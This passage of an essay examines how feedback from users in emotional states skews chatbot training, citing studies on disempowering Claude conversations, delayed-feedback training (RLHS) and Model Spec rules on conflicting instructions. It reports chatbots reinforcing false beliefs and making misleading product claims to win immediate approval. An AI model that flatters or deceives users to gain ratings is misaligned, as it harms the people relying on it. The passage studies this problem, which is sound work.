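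Anthropic estimates that severe cases involving false beliefs occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, those involving value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and those involving actions in 1 in 6,000. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and disempowerment potential was higher when users were more vulnerable. This fits the worry that chatbots may most mislead people who are upset, though the researchers' definition of vulnerability also covers longer-lasting troubles such as illness or debt.

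Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

The share of thumbs-up ratings for value judgements and actions fell below average when the conversation contained signs that the harm had happened, for example that a user had sent a message Claude had drafted. Some users wrote that they instantly regretted the message or that "it wasn't me". But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations more favourably than average.

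Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations and did not ask the same people twice, so this doesn't prove that people approve at first and change their minds later. The signs they used to identify actual harm often included expressions of regret. A conversation in which someone says they regret following the advice is likely to get a thumbs-down, so the selection of cases partly explains the low ratings. People who click the buttons may also differ from other users. The evidence for initial approval is stronger than the evidence for a later reversal.

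Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would favour such answers. They wrote 360 artificial requests designed to elicit disempowering answers from a chatbot, generated 32 answers to each, and picked the best using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more answers neither raised nor lowered the share of selected answers that were disempowering by much.

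### Four remedies

In the office worker's example, we can calculate what it would take for the calmer answer to win.

| Remedy | What reverses the result | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again later | More than 40% of ratings get a second, calm rating | Few people may reply, and the company has to keep the conversation |
| Record the state | Nothing until someone decides how to use the record | Loss of privacy, and mistakes about people's moods |
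| Give calm ratings more weight | Each calm rating counts more than twice as much as an upset one | Paternalism towards people in distress |
| Ask users which state to trust | It depends on their answers | People may misjudge the other state, and the system still has to recognise it |

**Asking again later.** The first figure assumes that everyone who replies is calm by then, and that those who reply resemble those who don't. Either assumption could be wrong. Many buyers ignore a free right to cancel, so a request to re-rate last week's chat may get few replies.

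In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to get the benefit of later ratings without waiting for them. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers who could not see all of a product's features. In the usual method, a judge rated the advice as soon as the conversation ended. In the new method, a simulated shopper first decided whether to buy, a language model worked out the result, and the judge rated the advice after seeing that result. A chatbot gains nothing under the new method by falsely claiming that a television is high-resolution, because the judge learns that the claim is false.

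A language model was the judge in training, but Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 people. Participants received a requirement for a product, asked a chatbot questions from a short menu, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| Feedback used in training | First rating | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
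|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable one, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. The chatbots' first ratings hardly differed, so a company that collected only those would have had little reason to prefer the better chatbot.

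This is strong evidence for delayed feedback when people have received false information. But Liang and colleagues' shoppers changed their ratings because they had learned a fact, and nothing in the experiment put them in a hot state. The office worker may have known every relevant fact when he asked for the furious reply. A simulated outcome could help him only if it showed the judge what the worker would think the next morning, which is much harder to work out than whether a television has a certain feature.

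Later ratings are also unreliable when the influence lasts. The Claude users who acted on false beliefs still approved, and so would Bob after his conversion. People may even judge worse once they are calm. Someone who valued simple reassurance during a panic attack may think it excessive a week later, having forgotten how little else they could take in.

Some changes of mind are noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Someone with a fixed preference who picks their favourite 80% of the time would also agree with themselves in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, so the result gives no evidence that the participants' states had changed. Because slight preferences were less consistent, the researchers tested their models only on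 pairs where people had called one answer much better. That filter would remove few choices made in anger, which tends to make preferences stronger.

To record the state people are in when they give feedback, a company could ask them how they feel or have a model infer it from their words or voice. Asking interrupts the conversation, and people in the middle of a quarrel may not see themselves as angry. Inferring the state avoids the interruption but creates a record of when each person was frightened, lonely or furious. The company could use that record to improve its answers or to choose the best moment to sell something, and users may reasonably object to either use.

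A model can also infer the office worker's state incorrectly. If it is right 80% of the time, 27% of the comparisons it labels calm come from upset moments. Answer A wins 39% of the comparisons labeled calm, compared with 20% of those made when the worker was actually calm.

Existing reward models do not seem to use information about a user's state consistently. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) had three reward models score answers to 127 questions under seven conditions, which included different descriptions of the user. The same answers received different scores under different conditions. For distressed and vulnerable users, one model raised its scores the most (+0.76) and another lowered them the most (−1.12).

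The study assumes that a good reward model would give an answer the same score whoever the user was. That is too strict, because a long technical answer could suit a calm person and overwhelm a distressed one. But two models that score the same answers in opposite directions cannot both be right about distressed people, so adding a label for the user's mood is not enough. The reward model would also need ratings from people in each state.

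For paid raters, it may be more practical to record the conditions they work under. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest estimating session length from timestamps and tracking the share of distressing requests a rater has recently seen. Neither measure requires guessing a rater's mood, but raters may not welcome another way for their employer to monitor them.

**Giving calm ratings more weight** requires recording each rater's state, which raises the same privacy problems, and someone must choose the weight. In the example, B wins only if calm ratings count more than twice as much as upset ones. The result also depends on what the company averages. If 40% of ratings come from upset moments, B wins with 52% when the company counts comparisons. If it instead fits a separate score gap for each state and averages the gaps, A wins narrowly because the upset preference is stronger, and no technical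 rule determines which average is correct.

The larger drawback is paternalism. A company that gives less weight to ratings from distressed people has decided that they don't know what helps them, when they may be the only ones who do. If a grieving person prefers a short, kind answer to a list of practical steps, a calm rater's preference for the list is poor evidence of what would help that person. Giving calm ratings extra weight is easier to defend when the consequences come after the feeling has passed, as with the furious email.

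The company could ask users which state to trust. On a quiet day, the office worker could tell the chatbot to discourage him from sending angry messages, while the grieving person could ask it simply to listen. This gives the company less power over its users, but the chatbot must still recognise when a user is angry. A person who has rarely been very angry may also give an instruction that they later find unbearable, and it is unclear whether they should then be able to cancel it.

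### Earlier and later instructions

Carroll and colleagues give an example of that last problem. Alice has health problems, so she tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October version, a user's later instruction replaced an earlier one that it contradicted, unless a higher-ranking rule prevented this. Read literally, this gives Alice her fast food. The document also let users easily override as many of its rules as possible, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". These rules are sensible when someone changes the format of a report, but they give people little ability to bind themselves to an earlier decision.

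OpenAI has since revised the document, and in October 2026 it reorganised the guidance around five core values, including human agency and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". A new subsection covers how earlier conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what people want, which gives a model more reason to take Alice's first instruction into account.

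Neither value settles her case. Refusing to order the fast food could support her agency, because she chose the refusal earlier, but so could ordering it, because that is what she chooses now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

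OpenAI's clearest statement on the conflict between short-term and long-term interests concerns its own incentives. In a separate explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI commits to optimising answers "for user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". This commitment rules out keeping the office worker angry to make him chat for longer, but leaves open whether he should judge the benefit that night or the next morning. Training may also fail to make a model follow written principles. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution the company wrote for it.

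When waiting would do little harm, a chatbot can avoid choosing between the two states. It could write the office worker's reply and offer to save it until morning, and make the same offer to anyone drafting a message that would be hard to take back. The company would not need to infer his mood, and he could still send the message at once. Alice's assistant could remind her of her earlier instruction and the reasons for it, then ask whether she has changed her mind or just wants an exception tonight. Her answer might still come from the craving, but she would have considered the question with those reasons available to her.
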